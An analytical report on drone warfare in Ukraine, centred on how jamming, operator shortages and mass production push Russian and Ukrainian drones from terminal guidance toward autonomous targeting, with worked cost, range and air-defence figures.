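# Ilya Kramnik on the drone war in Ukraine and the move toward autonomous weapons

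## Who Ilya Kramnik is and what autonomy means in a drone

Ilya Kramnik is a Russian military commentator and a research fellow at IMEMO, the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. His subjects include the war in Ukraine, where Russia began a full-scale invasion in February 2022 and where small unmanned aircraft now cause a large share of the deaths. Both armies defend themselves against these drones with electronic warfare (EW), which jams or fakes the radio and satellite signals a weapon depends on. One thesis about the war is that jamming and the mass use of drones together push both armies toward weapons that find and strike targets by themselves, and that armies will begin later wars with such weapons. The thesis is hard to judge because commentators use "autonomous" both for a drone that follows a vehicle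 its pilot has chosen and for one that attacks a vehicle no person has chosen.

### Kramnik's posts and texts

Kramnik works at IMEMO in a unit that dates from 2021 and forecasts economic and security risks, according to IMEMO's *Center for Strategic Planning*, a staff page with news from May 2026. He also writes for the Russian business magazine Profil, and his author page, Профиль's *Илья Крамник*, lists him as a military commentator. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a foreign-policy think tank that the Russian state founded, includes him in its undated list, *Experts*.

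Kramnik's recent remarks on drones concern where the parts come from. He said in an interview that Ukraine's drones consist overwhelmingly of Chinese parts and materials. Теляшев (2026), in *Эксперт*, wrote up the interview on 20 July for Vesti, the news service of Russia's state broadcaster. Kramnik added that the European Union had just allowed Ukraine to buy such parts with European money. He argued that the European arms industry deserved no credit, because he saw no new European designs, only the political will to set up assembly lines and pay for them. He gave no figures for the Chinese share.

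Kramnik also addressed missile production and industrial policy in 2026. In a second Vesti interview of 20 July, reported by Куницына (2026) in *Эксперт Крамник*, he said that Ukraine could build ballistic missiles only with European support and that Russia would destroy any large production site it found. He granted that Ukrainian engineers know a great deal about missiles, though much less about air defence. In his Profil article of 6 November, *Перспективы развития оборонной промышленности Сибири и Дальнего Востока* (2026), he argues that Russia should prioritise industrial growth east of the Urals in the coming decades.

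The drone interview does not cover jamming, autonomy or artificial intelligence. It is therefore not evidence that Kramnik thinks jamming drives the move to drones that guide themselves, and it does not show what he would mean by "autonomy", though he may have written about both elsewhere. Russian law also limits what an analyst in his position can publish. Since March 2022, spreading "knowingly false" information about the armed forces has been punishable under the criminal code by up to 15 years in prison, and repeatedly "discrediting" them is also a crime.

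### How a person flies a drone

Small drones took over work that larger aircraft could no longer do. Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025) recounts how Russia lost nearly a dozen modern fighters and bombers in the first two weeks of the invasion, stopped sending warplanes beyond the front line, and by the end of 2022 kept them away from the front altogether. Large strike drones such as Ukraine's Turkish-built Bayraktar were also vulnerable to medium-range air defences. Armies still needed to see and hit things behind the enemy's line without risking an expensive aircraft.

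The FPV drone meets that need at short range. It is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through its own camera ("first-person view"), usually into the target. The camera sends live video by radio to the pilot's goggles, and the pilot's stick movements travel back to the drone on a second radio channel, the command channel. A pilot who loses the video can't see where the drone is going, and one who loses the command channel can still see but can't steer. Crews use these drones against vehicles, dugouts and single soldiers, mostly within a couple of dozen kilometres of the launch point.

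The range of the radio link depends heavily on antenna height, because radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines and the earth curves away beneath them. Over smooth ground, two antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ (in metres) can reach each other over roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. For a pilot's antenna at 2 metres and a drone at 100 metres, the range is about 47 kilometres. When the drone drops to 2 metres to hit a vehicle, the range falls below 12 kilometres, and trees, houses and hills cut it much further. The link is therefore weakest in the last seconds before impact, even without jamming. According to Re: Russia (2024), crews do best to launch from high ground, and otherwise lose the connection unless a second drone relays the signal. Strong wind, heavy rain and frost also make the drones ineffective.

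A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies. The cable carries both the picture and the commands, so radio jamming cannot cut the link. However, the drone has to carry the weight of the spool, it can fly no farther than the length of the cable, and the cable can snag or break.

A long-range drone, by contrast, often has no pilot. It is a one-way attack drone that flies tens to thousands of kilometres to strike behind the front. The best-known type is Russia's Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136. Before launch, the crew loads the target's coordinates and a list of points along the route. In flight, the autopilot usually gets the drone's position from navigation satellites, compares it with the planned route and corrects the course. Motion sensors can bridge a gap in the satellite signal, but their errors add up with time. Some drones use visual navigation instead, finding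 their position by comparing camera images with stored maps. These drones navigate automatically, but a person chooses the target, a fixed site such as a refinery, before launch.

Coordinates loaded at launch are useless against a moving target such as a truck. A drone cruising at 150 kilometres per hour needs 80 minutes to cover 200 kilometres, and in that time a truck at 60 kilometres per hour can drive 80 kilometres. Either a person must still be able to see and steer when the drone arrives, for instance over a satellite link, or software on board must find the target. Vasily Dandykin, a retired Russian navy captain quoted in Lenta.ru's *Военный эксперт высказался о развитии дронов ВСУ* (2026), mentioned both solutions in June when he called Ukrainian drones with a range of up to 200 kilometres, together with the Starlink satellite network and artificial intelligence, the main problem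 for the defence. Kyiv Post's *Drone Wall and NATO, Ceasefire Ends in Explosions, and Whither Crimea*, a review of the fighting around the ceasefire of 9–11 May, described Ukraine's medium-range drones as systematically closing the supply roads to Crimea.

### The scale of drone use in 2026

Most counts of drones come from the warring parties, and few measure the same thing. *Rosja i Białoruś tworzą wojska dronowe* (Dyner, 2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, provides a useful baseline. It puts Russia's use at about 3,500 unmanned systems a day in July 2025, or some 100,000 a month. That number covers strikes as well as reconnaissance, electronic warfare, finding enemy artillery, laying and clearing mines, and carrying supplies.

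A year later, on 17 July 2026, Russia's Defence Ministry said that the supply of drones to the army had more than doubled compared with 2025, according to *drone warfare*, a topic page of the state agency Sputnik. If daily use had grown at the same rate, it would now exceed 7,000 drones, but supply and use are different quantities, and the ministry has every reason to report growth. The same page carries the ministry's claim that Russian air defences shot down 5,000 drones in a single week, or about 700 a day. *ВС РФ планируют подготовить 70 тыс. специалистов по беспилотникам* (Сухоруков, 2026), published by Profil in March, reported that the Russian forces also planned to train more than 70,000 drone specialists during 2026.

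In early 2025, the New York Times attributed about 70% of all casualties to drones, according to Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025). This is the best-known estimate, but it predates the growth in Russia's drone supply, so it is at most a rough guide to 2026.

On 3 June 2026, the opening day of the St Petersburg economic forum, Ukrainian drones struck Kronstadt, more than 800 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and set an oil depot on fire. In *How Russia Kills and How Ukraine Resists*, Albats (2026) discussed the attack with Ilya Abishev, a military analyst at the BBC's Russian Service. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reported in July that strikes on refineries and transport a hundred kilometres or more behind the line had forced the Defence Ministry to start rebuilding Russia's air defences. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, promised a layered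 system covering the whole country by November.

### Three degrees of autonomy

Suppose a truck is driving along a supply road behind the front and a drone is on its way to the same road. The drone may carry much the same camera and computer in each of the three cases below, but a person's role in choosing the truck as a target differs.

In the first degree of autonomy, the pilot sees the truck in the video and marks it on the screen. Software then searches each new frame for the patch that best matches the marked one, measures how far it is from the centre of the picture, and turns the drone until the patch is back in the middle. This is called terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen. The software does not have to tell a truck from a tank, because it only follows a pattern, and it can lose that pattern when the truck drives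 under trees or into smoke. Once the pilot has marked the truck, the drone can still hit it if the radio link breaks.

The person who picks a target may not be the one who found it. A scout may report a truck, and a pilot elsewhere may decide to attack it. *Враг на ладони. Как цифровизация и ИИ изменили войну в Украине*, Барышников's report for Radio Liberty, describes Ukraine's Delta system, which lets soldiers follow the battlefield on a phone in real time. The US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, praised the system before a Senate committee in May, according to the report. Such a network speeds up the choice of target, but a person still makes it.

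Russia's Tyuvik drone belongs to this first degree, going by its developers' account. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) summarised that account in June: operators choose the target, and the drone then carries out the strike by itself, without needing satellite navigation or contact with the pilot. Russian drone experts said that the autopilot relies on preloaded maps and image recognition. These claims come from people with a product to promote, and the institute added that both Russia and Ukraine had had trouble with machine vision.

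In the second degree, the software proposes the truck as a target and a person decides whether to approve it. Engineers train the software to recognise trucks using many labelled pictures. For each frame, it then returns boxes, each with a label and a score for how well the contents fit that label. The operator sees the boxed truck and accepts or rejects it. The link must work at that moment, but a still picture and a one-word answer require far less data than continuous video. The value of the approval depends on the quality of the picture and how long the operator has to look.

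One example is the Kub-10ME, a Russian flying-wing drone with a 10-kilogram warhead and a range of 100 kilometres. Yuri Knutov, a historian of Russia's air defence forces, said in August in Говорит Москва's *Военный эксперт не увидел рисков при внедрении элементов ИИ в боеприпасы* (2026) that artificial intelligence on the drone finds targets but the operator still decides whether to strike. A description of the design cannot show whether crews under fire reject many of the targets the system proposes.

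In the third degree, autonomous targeting, the drone finds, picks and strikes the truck without a person approving the strike. People still make choices before launch, but in general terms: which stretch of road, during which hours, what kind of vehicle, and how high the score must be before the drone attacks. After launch, the drone needs no link.

The lack of human approval matters most where military vehicles are rare. Suppose one truck in ten on a road is military, and the software flags 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. Of 100 trucks, it will flag 9.5 military and 4.5 civilian ones, so nearly a third of the trucks it marks for attack are civilian. In the second degree of autonomy, an operator has a chance to reject these. In the third, the only remedies are better software, a stricter threshold that misses more military trucks, or restricting the drone to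 roads without civilian traffic.

Evidence that Russia has reached this degree of autonomy comes mainly from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister known by the call sign Flash. According to his account in Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026), a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, attacked a Ukrainian military site at the end of June 2026 with only a camera and a computer on board and no control antenna. Without the antenna, nobody could have been steering it by radio, but the computer did not necessarily choose the target, because the crew could have loaded the site's position and picture before launch.

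Beskrestnov went further in September. According to *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, an article for the Russian state outlet RT (Скубей, 2026), he said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in this field and already had autonomous drones controlled by artificial intelligence, the V2U and the new Molniya. He also said that the Russian software could recognise a soldier by the weapon he carries, and that Ukraine was not yet using such technology on a large scale. Recognising armed men is a stronger sign of autonomy than a missing antenna, since it means looking for a kind of target instead of flying to a known place. Yet a drone of the second degree needs the same ability. Evidence that no one confirmed the strike would settle the matter. A wreck with no means of communication would come close if the drone had hit a vehicle nobody could have known about in advance.

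Both accounts reached Russian readers through outlets with an interest in them. RT belongs to the state, and Life.ru receives money from Russia's digital ministry. An adviser in Kyiv may want to alarm his government into spending more. Still, an admission that the enemy is ahead is stronger evidence than a boast by the enemy would be.

Maxim Kondratyev, who founded a Russian training centre for drone pilots, uses the word more loosely. He said in Lenta.ru's *Названы два ключевых направления автономного управления дронами в России* (2026) that Russia already uses "autonomous control" based on artificial intelligence, for now almost only in the military. That description would fit both a drone that keeps its course without satellites and one that hunts trucks unaided. Kateryna Bondar is more careful in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026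 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Bondar finds that Russia is moving toward autonomous decision-making step by step, above all in the weapons of front-line units.

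## How jamming pushes drones toward guiding themselves

Kramnik's July 2026 remarks on drones concern Chinese parts, so the argument that jamming leads to autonomy has to rest on reports from soldiers, engineers and other analysts. In *The Digital War Is the New Reality*, from January 2026, Ruslan Pukhov, director of the Moscow defence think tank CAST, and Yuri Baluyevsky, chief of Russia's General Staff from 2004 to 2008, credit cheap miniature parts and better networks with bringing "hordes of drones" to the battlefield. They expect artificial intelligence to stay secondary for a long time. They also think the ability to use drones is growing faster than the ability to defend against them. If so, jamming may not yet hurt drones enough to force a change in how they find their targets.

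### Why the link fails close to the target

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency the drone listens to, and the link fails once the noise drowns the pilot's signal. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. At the drone, the ratio between the two is therefore roughly:

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

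If the jammer sits on the vehicle under attack, 10 kilometres from the pilot, and both transmit at the same power, their signals are equally strong when the drone is halfway there. One kilometre from the vehicle, the jamming is 81 times as strong as the pilot's signal, and at 100 metres it is almost 10,000 times as strong. By then the drone is also descending, so hills and trees are already weakening the pilot's signal.

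An FPV drone at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres a second. If jamming breaks the link 300 metres from the target, the pilot cannot steer it for only about eleven seconds, but that is long enough to miss a vehicle. TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025) reported that drones often went down before they reached their targets, in a war where both sides use millions of drones a year.

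It is harder to establish how often jamming succeeds. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps claimed in September 2025 that it suppressed up to 95% of enemy drones with jammers ranging from backpacks to fixed stations. It made the claim on the day honouring Ukraine's EW specialists, and "up to" may describe its best results. Radio jamming also can't stop fibre-optic drones, so the figure cannot hold in any sector where they make up more than 5% of the total. Still, many Russian drones could be jammed that summer. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) warned readers in August against thinking that Russia now flew only fibre-optic drones, because it would continue to have many radio-controlled ones.

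### Changing frequency, laying a cable or locking on

The cheapest way to counter a jammer is to move the drone's radio link to a frequency the jammer does not cover. The defender can then jam a wider band, but a jammer with a fixed amount of power puts half as much noise on each frequency when it covers twice the band. The defender therefore has to buy more jammers or stronger ones. The advantage lasts only until the defender has done so, and the drone's makers have to pay for new radios each time. Crowding also limits the choice of frequencies, because hundreds of drones and the army's own radios share the same spectrum. Changing frequency still leaves the pilot to choose the target and fly the drone to the end.

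Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable have no radio link to jam. Russia was the first to use them on a large scale. A Ukrainian flight instructor told RBC-Ukraine in July 2025 that Ukraine's fibre-optic drones had not yet reached the level of Russia's, although many companies were working on them and the digital ministry was testing samples. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian developers were putting cable into cheaper drones, and that Russia was trying to build more fibre-optic drones to intercept Ukraine's heavy bomber drones.

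The institute also described reports of fibre-optic drones that serve as relays for other drones and extend their range to as much as 60 kilometres. The cable covers part of the distance and radio covers the rest. This reduces fibre's main drawback, its limited reach, but brings back a radio link that can be jammed. The cable still adds weight and tends to snag, and each drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight.

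Terminal guidance steers the drone through the last seconds of its attack without the control link, so the attack can continue after the link fails. It needs a computer and the camera the drone already carries. It is weakest when the target moves out of sight. A truck at 60 kilometres per hour travels 33 metres in two seconds, so a tracker that loses it behind a row of trees may be aimed at the wrong patch of road when the view clears. A person would guess where the truck will come out, but simple tracking software doesn't. Software that predicts the truck's path will fail if the driver brakes or turns.

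A dummy vehicle has to deceive the pilot if the drone has terminal guidance, because the pilot picks the target, but only the software if the drone has autonomous targeting. In October 2026, Maksym Savanevskyi discussed both jamming and dummy targets in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* and explained why EW may lose its effect on drones with AI guidance. If it does, armies may shift money from jammers to decoys, nets and guns.

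### What a hit costs

An army that has to choose between these replies can compare them with a simple formula:

cost per hit = price of a drone ÷ share that hit

The best-known hit rates come from Bondar's March 2025 paper for CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar put the success rate at 10 to 20% for drones under manual control and at around 70 to 80% for drones that steer themselves to the target. According to the 7th Air Assault Corps' *Artificial Intelligence and Space Technologies* (2025), five drones at up to $3,000 each can destroy a tank, for a total of up to $15,000. If one hit is enough, five drones per tank implies a 20% hit rate, the top of Bondar's range for manual control.

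If a drone costs $3,000 and 15% of manually guided drones hit their targets, each hit costs $20,000. If terminal guidance raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $4,000. If the computer and software add $300 to each drone, the cost per hit rises to $4,400, still less than a quarter of the cost with manual guidance. At these hit rates, terminal guidance saves money unless it makes a drone at least five times as expensive, whatever the drone's original price.

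The comparison probably overstates the benefit of guidance. Crews may keep their guided drones for clear days and easy targets, and a drone that reaches a tank does not always disable it. The savings also depend on how heavily the enemy jams. With no jamming, if 60% of manually flown drones hit, each hit costs $5,000 and guidance saves only $600 of that. Jamming increases the savings because it lowers the manual hit rate and barely affects the guided one.

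The same calculation gives no reason to take the choice of target away from the pilot. In the earlier example of a supply road where one truck in ten is military, only about two-thirds of the trucks the software marked were military. If a drone with autonomous targeting costs the same and hits its target as often as one whose pilot chooses the target, each hit on a military truck costs about $6,500 instead of $4,400. The calculation doesn't count the loss of the civilian trucks it destroys. Autonomous targeting becomes cheaper only where a pilot can't mark a target or where the pilot's time is scarce.

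### Long-range drones without satellites

Satellite navigation is easier to jam than a pilot's radio link. Navigation satellites orbit some 20,000 kilometres up. A jammer 20 kilometres from the drone is a thousand times closer, so each watt it transmits arrives about a million times stronger than a watt from a satellite. A transmitter on the ground can also send false satellite signals, which make the drone miscalculate its position and steer toward the wrong place.

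Motion sensors cannot replace the satellites for long. They measure acceleration, and the autopilot adds the measurements up to work out speed and position. A small constant error in acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of time:

position error = ½ × error in acceleration × time²

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the drone 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. At 150 kilometres per hour, the drone flies only 25 kilometres in ten minutes, and a refinery may lie hundreds of kilometres behind the front.

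Visual navigation stops this growth, because each successful match between the camera image and the stored map gives the drone a fresh position. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), an investigation with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, traces the idea to the American Tomahawk cruise missile, which compared pictures of the ground with stored ones in the 1980s. Newer systems are cheaper and smaller. According to the investigation, they work with an ordinary camera and little power, and developers can move them from one drone or missile to another. An ordinary camera still can't see the ground through cloud or fog or in the dark, and it finds little to match over snow, open water and bare fields. The map also goes out of date when the ground changes.

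Long-range drones can become almost immune to jamming while a person still picks every target, because the crew loads the target before launch. Even a drone that must recognise a refinery on arrival needs only a picture of it from the crew.

Beskrestnov expects Ukraine to need such a solution soon for its long-range drones. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he predicts that EW will sooner or later cover all of Russia and make satellite navigation impossible there, as he says it already is in Ukraine. He also thinks it is only a matter of time before Russia's Shaheds use neural networks to identify targets. The loss of satellite navigation explains Ukraine's need, but it explains the change to the Shaheds only so far as a drone must recognise a site that somebody has already chosen.

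In LB.ua's *Лерой офіцер СБС* in July 2026, "Leroy", an officer in a long-range unit of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, argued that artificial intelligence would not replace the pilot. His unit plans routes around Russian air defences and changes them. Pilots have an interest in saying this, but a navigation camera does not do the planning he describes.

### When the link fails before anyone has seen the target

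Whether jamming calls for autonomous targeting depends on how far from the target the link fails and how far away the pilot can recognise the target on the screen. Suppose a pilot can make out a military truck from 500 metres. If the link fails at 300 metres, the pilot has about seven seconds to mark the truck, and terminal guidance then steers the drone into it. If the link fails at 3 kilometres, the drone must fly another 2.5 kilometres to reach the point where the pilot could have recognised the truck. That takes about 90 seconds, in which the truck may have driven another 1.5 kilometres. Only software that searches the road could then find it.

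A small jammer on a vehicle pushes armies toward terminal guidance, while a belt of jamming many kilometres deep could push them toward greater autonomy. An army facing such a belt can instead send a fibre-optic drone, put a relay closer to the target, use drones without a link only against buildings and other fixed sites, or use a different weapon.

Russia's army took some of these alternatives in 2026. *Асиметрична відповідь*, an opinion article published by LB.ua in May that year, argues that after Russian forces lost the use of Starlink in occupied territory, they tied everything to fibre-optic cable and glide bombs, which are winged bombs that aircraft release from a distance. It puts the number of glide bombs at 100 to 130 a day. This is one Ukrainian commentator's reading, and "everything" is too strong, because Ukrainians were also finding Russian drones without any link at the time.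 But the article describes an army that lost an important link and turned mainly to weapons that need no artificial intelligence to choose a target.

Ukraine may face a similar test. Гаврилова's *Хищный «Ястреб»*, published in Izvestia in October 2026, reported that Russian developers were working on a jammer called Yastreb ("hawk"), which is meant to cut a strike drone's satellite link as the drone approaches its target. The article called it a Starlink killer. If it works only on the approach, a pilot may already have seen and marked the target, and terminal guidance would be enough. If it works from much farther out, Ukraine's medium-range drones will lose the link their pilots use to find moving trucks.

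### From the first sightings to the V2U and Molniya

In early 2025, the evidence suggested that drones were partly autonomous. Bondar found in the March report on Ukraine that artificial intelligence helped with particular tasks, such as recognising and tracking targets or flying the last stretch. The systems could sometimes operate without direct human control, but they typically did not find, select and attack a target by themselves.

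Soon afterwards, Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare* (2025) relayed Beskrestnov's May account of a more advanced Russian strike drone, of unknown type, with artificial intelligence on board. He said it had first appeared in February 2025 in Sumy, a city near the Russian border, and was becoming more common in eastern Ukraine. It is unclear from his account whether the drone he had seen chose its own targets.

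*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Kateryna Stepanenko's June report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes two armies racing to develop such drones but still short of that revolution. According to Stepanenko, their aims included getting past jamming, needing fewer operators and overcoming human limits in identifying targets. An army could want the last two even if nobody jammed its drones, so progress toward autonomy does not by itself prove that jamming caused it.

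By April 2026, the assessment of Russia had changed. Bondar's CSIS report on Russia concluded that Russia had likely used a fully autonomous drone in combat and was still changing how it used the system, despite the resulting civilian casualties. The main evidence was the V2U drone. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone, but found a computer powerful enough to run perception and decision-making software.

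The missing parts are the strongest physical evidence so far, but as with the Molniya that had no antenna, the crew could have chosen the target before launch. The civilian casualties may have occurred because the software confused civilian and military objects, the crew chose a civilian target, or the drone flew off course. "Likely" is therefore about the right word for the conclusion that the V2U selects targets itself.

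Russia used V2U drones to attack petrol stations in Kharkiv, a large city, in May 2026, according to Gwara Media. Petrol stations are fixed sites, so the attacks are little evidence of how the V2U selects targets. Gwara Media also dates the use of AI control in the V2U and the new Molniya to 2026, more than a year after the sighting in Sumy. Either the unknown drone in Sumy was a different type, the software came later than the airframe, or one of the dates is wrong.

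Life.ru headed its account of the June attack by a Molniya without an antenna with Beskrestnov's claim that Russia was training military artificial intelligence on these drones. If he is right, the attack may have been a trial, and therefore weak evidence of how the army normally fights. But the Molniya is cheap and Russia already has many uses for it. The Institute for the Study of War had reported versions of it carrying smaller drones toward Ukrainian supply routes since at least August 2025. Software that works on it could therefore spread much faster than software that needs a special aircraft.

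Ukraine was moving in the same direction, though there is less evidence that its drones choose their own targets. RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"* (2026) reported in July that Ukraine was learning to use artificial intelligence to get its drones past Russian jamming and air defences. This could mean only terminal guidance and visual navigation, which would be consistent with Beskrestnov's statement in September that Ukraine did not yet use Russia's kind of target recognition on a large scale.

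AIN and Molfar say Russia already uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock onto targets automatically and keep their course after losing contact with the operator. They also cite Ukrainian intelligence reports that drones and cruise missiles are appearing that search for and choose their own targets. Ukrainian intelligence has better access to wrecks than anyone else outside Russia, but it also has a reason to stress the danger.

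Their investigation also shows how early the Russian work began. Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, spoke in 2022 about processing drone images in real time and navigating without GPS, and his name later appeared on patents for recognising military equipment automatically. In 2023 a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros told the Defence Ministry about talks with an artificial intelligence team on guidance for FPV drones. These projects had an obvious use in countering jamming, but also in letting drones carry out part of a mission without an operator's constant attention. Bondar also points to government policy. Russian federal and regional strategies prioritise both unmanned systems and artificial intelligence, mostly in civilian or dual-use terms, and a wartime economy can turn that investment into weapons whether or not the enemy uses jamming.

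## Mass use, scarce operators and the wars to come

Kramnik's July 2026 interview about the Chinese parts in Ukraine's drones is relevant to how many drones an army can build, but he didn't forecast later wars in it. Alexei Chadaev, who heads the Russian drone developer Ushkuynik, made such a forecast that month. According to Теляшев's *Эксперт назвал оружие будущего, но это не дроны* (2026), Chadaev said that mass-producing drones requires motors with neodymium magnets, and that neodymium is produced largely in China. He concluded that whether a big war breaks out by 2030 may depend partly on Beijing.

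An army that can get the parts still needs people to fly the drones. A factory can add a production line, but each new pilot needs training and then has to survive within a couple of dozen kilometres of an enemy who hunts drone crews. If drone production grows faster than the number of pilots, drones pile up in storage, and the army gains by letting software do part of the pilot's work.

### One operator with one drone or with five

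A simple formula shows how the number of operators limits an army's output:

strikes per day = operators × flights per operator × share that hit

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe either army. Suppose an army has 1,000 operators, each making six flights a day with one drone at a time. An operator who handles five drones at once makes 30 flights a day. Terminal guidance raises the share of flights that hit from 15% to 75%, in line with the ranges Bondar gave in 2025.

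| | Drones used per day | Share that hit | Strikes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone per operator, manual control | 6,000 | 15% | 900 |
| One drone per operator, terminal guidance | 6,000 | 75% | 4,500 |
| Five drones per operator, hit rate unchanged | 30,000 | 15% | 4,500 |
| Five drones per operator, terminal guidance | 30,000 | 75% | 22,500 |

If each operator controls one drone, delivering more than 6,000 drones a day adds no strikes, because no operators are free to fly the extra ones. Having each operator control five drones raises the number of strikes fivefold. Terminal guidance achieves the same increase with a fifth as many drones, and a person still chooses every target. An army short of both operators and drones would therefore do better to buy terminal guidance first.

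The gain from guidance may be smaller than this. Kirichenko (2025), in the US Army War College's online journal *War Room*, put the accuracy of FPV drones at 30–50% without artificial intelligence and around 80% with it. If 40% of manually flown drones hit, guidance only doubles the number of strikes, from 2,400 to 4,800 a day. Any further increase has to come from more operators or more drones per operator. Kirichenko's figure for drones without AI is at least 1.5 times Bondar's, perhaps because Bondar counts every drone launched and Kirichenko counts only those that get near the target.

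The figure of five drones comes from Thakur, a retired Indian Air Force pilot, who describes a drone that generates its own flight path, so that one operator can manage up to five. But managing five drones is easier than judging five targets. If each flight lasts 30 minutes and the operator needs three minutes to look at the target and decide, five drones take up half of the operator's time. If they take off at random moments, then when one finds its target, the chance that at least one of the other four also needs a decision is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. One drone then has to wait, and a truck moving at 60 kilometres per hour travels a kilometre for every minute of delay.

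If the operator decides in 30 seconds instead of three minutes, the chance of such a clash falls to about 7%. The operator still approves every strike, but has only half a minute to tell a military truck from a civilian one. Mass use can weaken human control in this way even if no one decides to abolish it.

Removing the approval would save just those 30 seconds. Nearly all the labour saved comes from letting software fly the drone rather than choose the target. A shortage of operators alone is therefore a poor argument for autonomous targeting. The argument is better when jamming cuts the link the operator would use to approve the strike, because the army would then need a pilot, a relay or a cable for each drone just to get the operator's decision through.

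### Whether pilots are the scarcest resource

Russia's figures do not clearly show a shortage of pilots. Its forces planned to train more than 70,000 drone specialists in 2026, and a rough projection from the Defence Ministry's supply figures suggests they use a little over 7,000 drones a day. If only one in ten of those specialists flew on a given day, each would have about one drone to fly. The comparison is crude, since a "specialist" may be a technician, the plan may have fallen short, and one sector may run out of pilots during an attack while another has plenty. But if pilots do fly only about one drone a day, additional drones would help the army more than software that lets one pilot fly five.

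If China stopped selling the drone parts Kramnik discusses, Ukraine would soon have more pilots than drones. Terminal guidance would then be more useful, because Ukraine would want each drone to hit its target, but having one person fly several drones would bring little gain.

A drone crew also includes people who carry the drones forward, charge the batteries, fit the explosives and repair what breaks. In Re: Russia's *Swarm From The Future* (2024), the British military analyst Jack Watling pointed out that drone operations can require more support staff than comparable operations, as well as special training. If a pilot and three helpers launch six drones a day, they average 1.5 per person. If software replaces the pilot and the helpers still launch six, the average rises by a third, to two. To gain more, the helpers would have to launch more drones, and software that flies the drones does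 not help them do that.

Ukraine has fewer people to draw on than Russia, and the Russian commentator Daniil Bezsonov believes it is looking for drone pilots abroad. In Миронов's *Эксперт прогнозирует полный переход Украины на дистанционное ведение войны* (2026), Bezsonov said on 1 July that Ukrainian soldiers were placing drones around the countryside and connecting them to a server. He said people in countries such as Brazil, Germany and the United States could then train online, fly the drones remotely and earn points for hits, which they could exchange for money. He expects Ukraine to move entirely to remote warfare within a few years.

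Bezsonov gave no example of a strike by a pilot abroad, and Russian state media have an interest in portraying Ukraine as dependent on foreigners. But his account describes a real alternative to autonomy, in which an army short of pilots spreads the work over more people instead of handing it to software. Remote pilots need a longer link that works throughout the flight, so heavy jamming would hurt them at least as much as pilots near the front.

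An army can copy software, so it could in principle install a new guidance program on thousands of drones in the time it takes to train one class of pilots. Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer of the Russian drone developer TsKBR, said in November that firmware updates, like those for a phone, made it possible to change a drone's characteristics and uses after assembly. RIA Novosti's *Эксперт рассказал, что революция дронов привела к "войне по подписке"* (2026) reports that he counts this among the causes of the drone revolution. However, an update cannot give a drone a faster computer, so the cheapest models in storage may never be able to recognise targets such as trucks.

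### How large raids strain air defence

Long-range drones mostly avoid the shortage of pilots, because a crew loads the route and target before launch and then moves on to the next drone. Defenders have to find, track and shoot down each one. They also have to protect every refinery, depot and airfield, while the attacker can send the whole raid at a few.

The number of drones that Russian officials reported shot down each night rose steeply in the months after Russia began to overhaul its air defences. *Российская ПВО перехватила 356 беспилотников за ночь, есть погибшие и пострадавшие* (Сидорова, 2026) gives 356 fixed-wing drones for the night to 28 July. *Над регионами России и Чёрным морем за ночь сбили 808 украинских беспилотников* (Петрова, 2026) gives 808 for the night to 22 October, including 163 approaching Moscow. *Российские силы ПВО с февраля 2022 года сбили 301.051 беспилотник*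 (Герцен, 2026) gives November's record as 1,441 in one night. Its total of 301,051 since the invasion began in February 2022 averages about 173 a day.

These figures are for single nights, and the November one is a record, so they exaggerate the trend. They include only drones that Russia says it shot down, so a rising count could mean larger raids, better defences or both. Because the count leaves out the drones that got through, the November record does not show whether Russia had finished its new layered system by that month, as Belousov had promised.

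Large raids are dangerous because the damage can grow much faster than the number of drones. Suppose a region's defences can engage 400 drones in a night and shoot down 90% of those they engage. If 400 drones arrive, 40 get through. If 800 arrive, the defences still engage only 400, and 440 get through. If every drone that gets through hits something, doubling the size of the raid causes eleven times as much damage. The real limit is less sharp, since crews can reload and jammers can affect many drones at once.

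Ammunition is one such limit. The Pantsir-S1, a Russian short-range air defence vehicle, carries two guns and twelve standard missiles ready to fire. Shooting down the 163 drones that approached Moscow in October with missiles alone would take at least 14 vehicles, even if every missile hit. Those vehicles would have to be near Moscow that night, so they could not also defend a refinery on the Volga.

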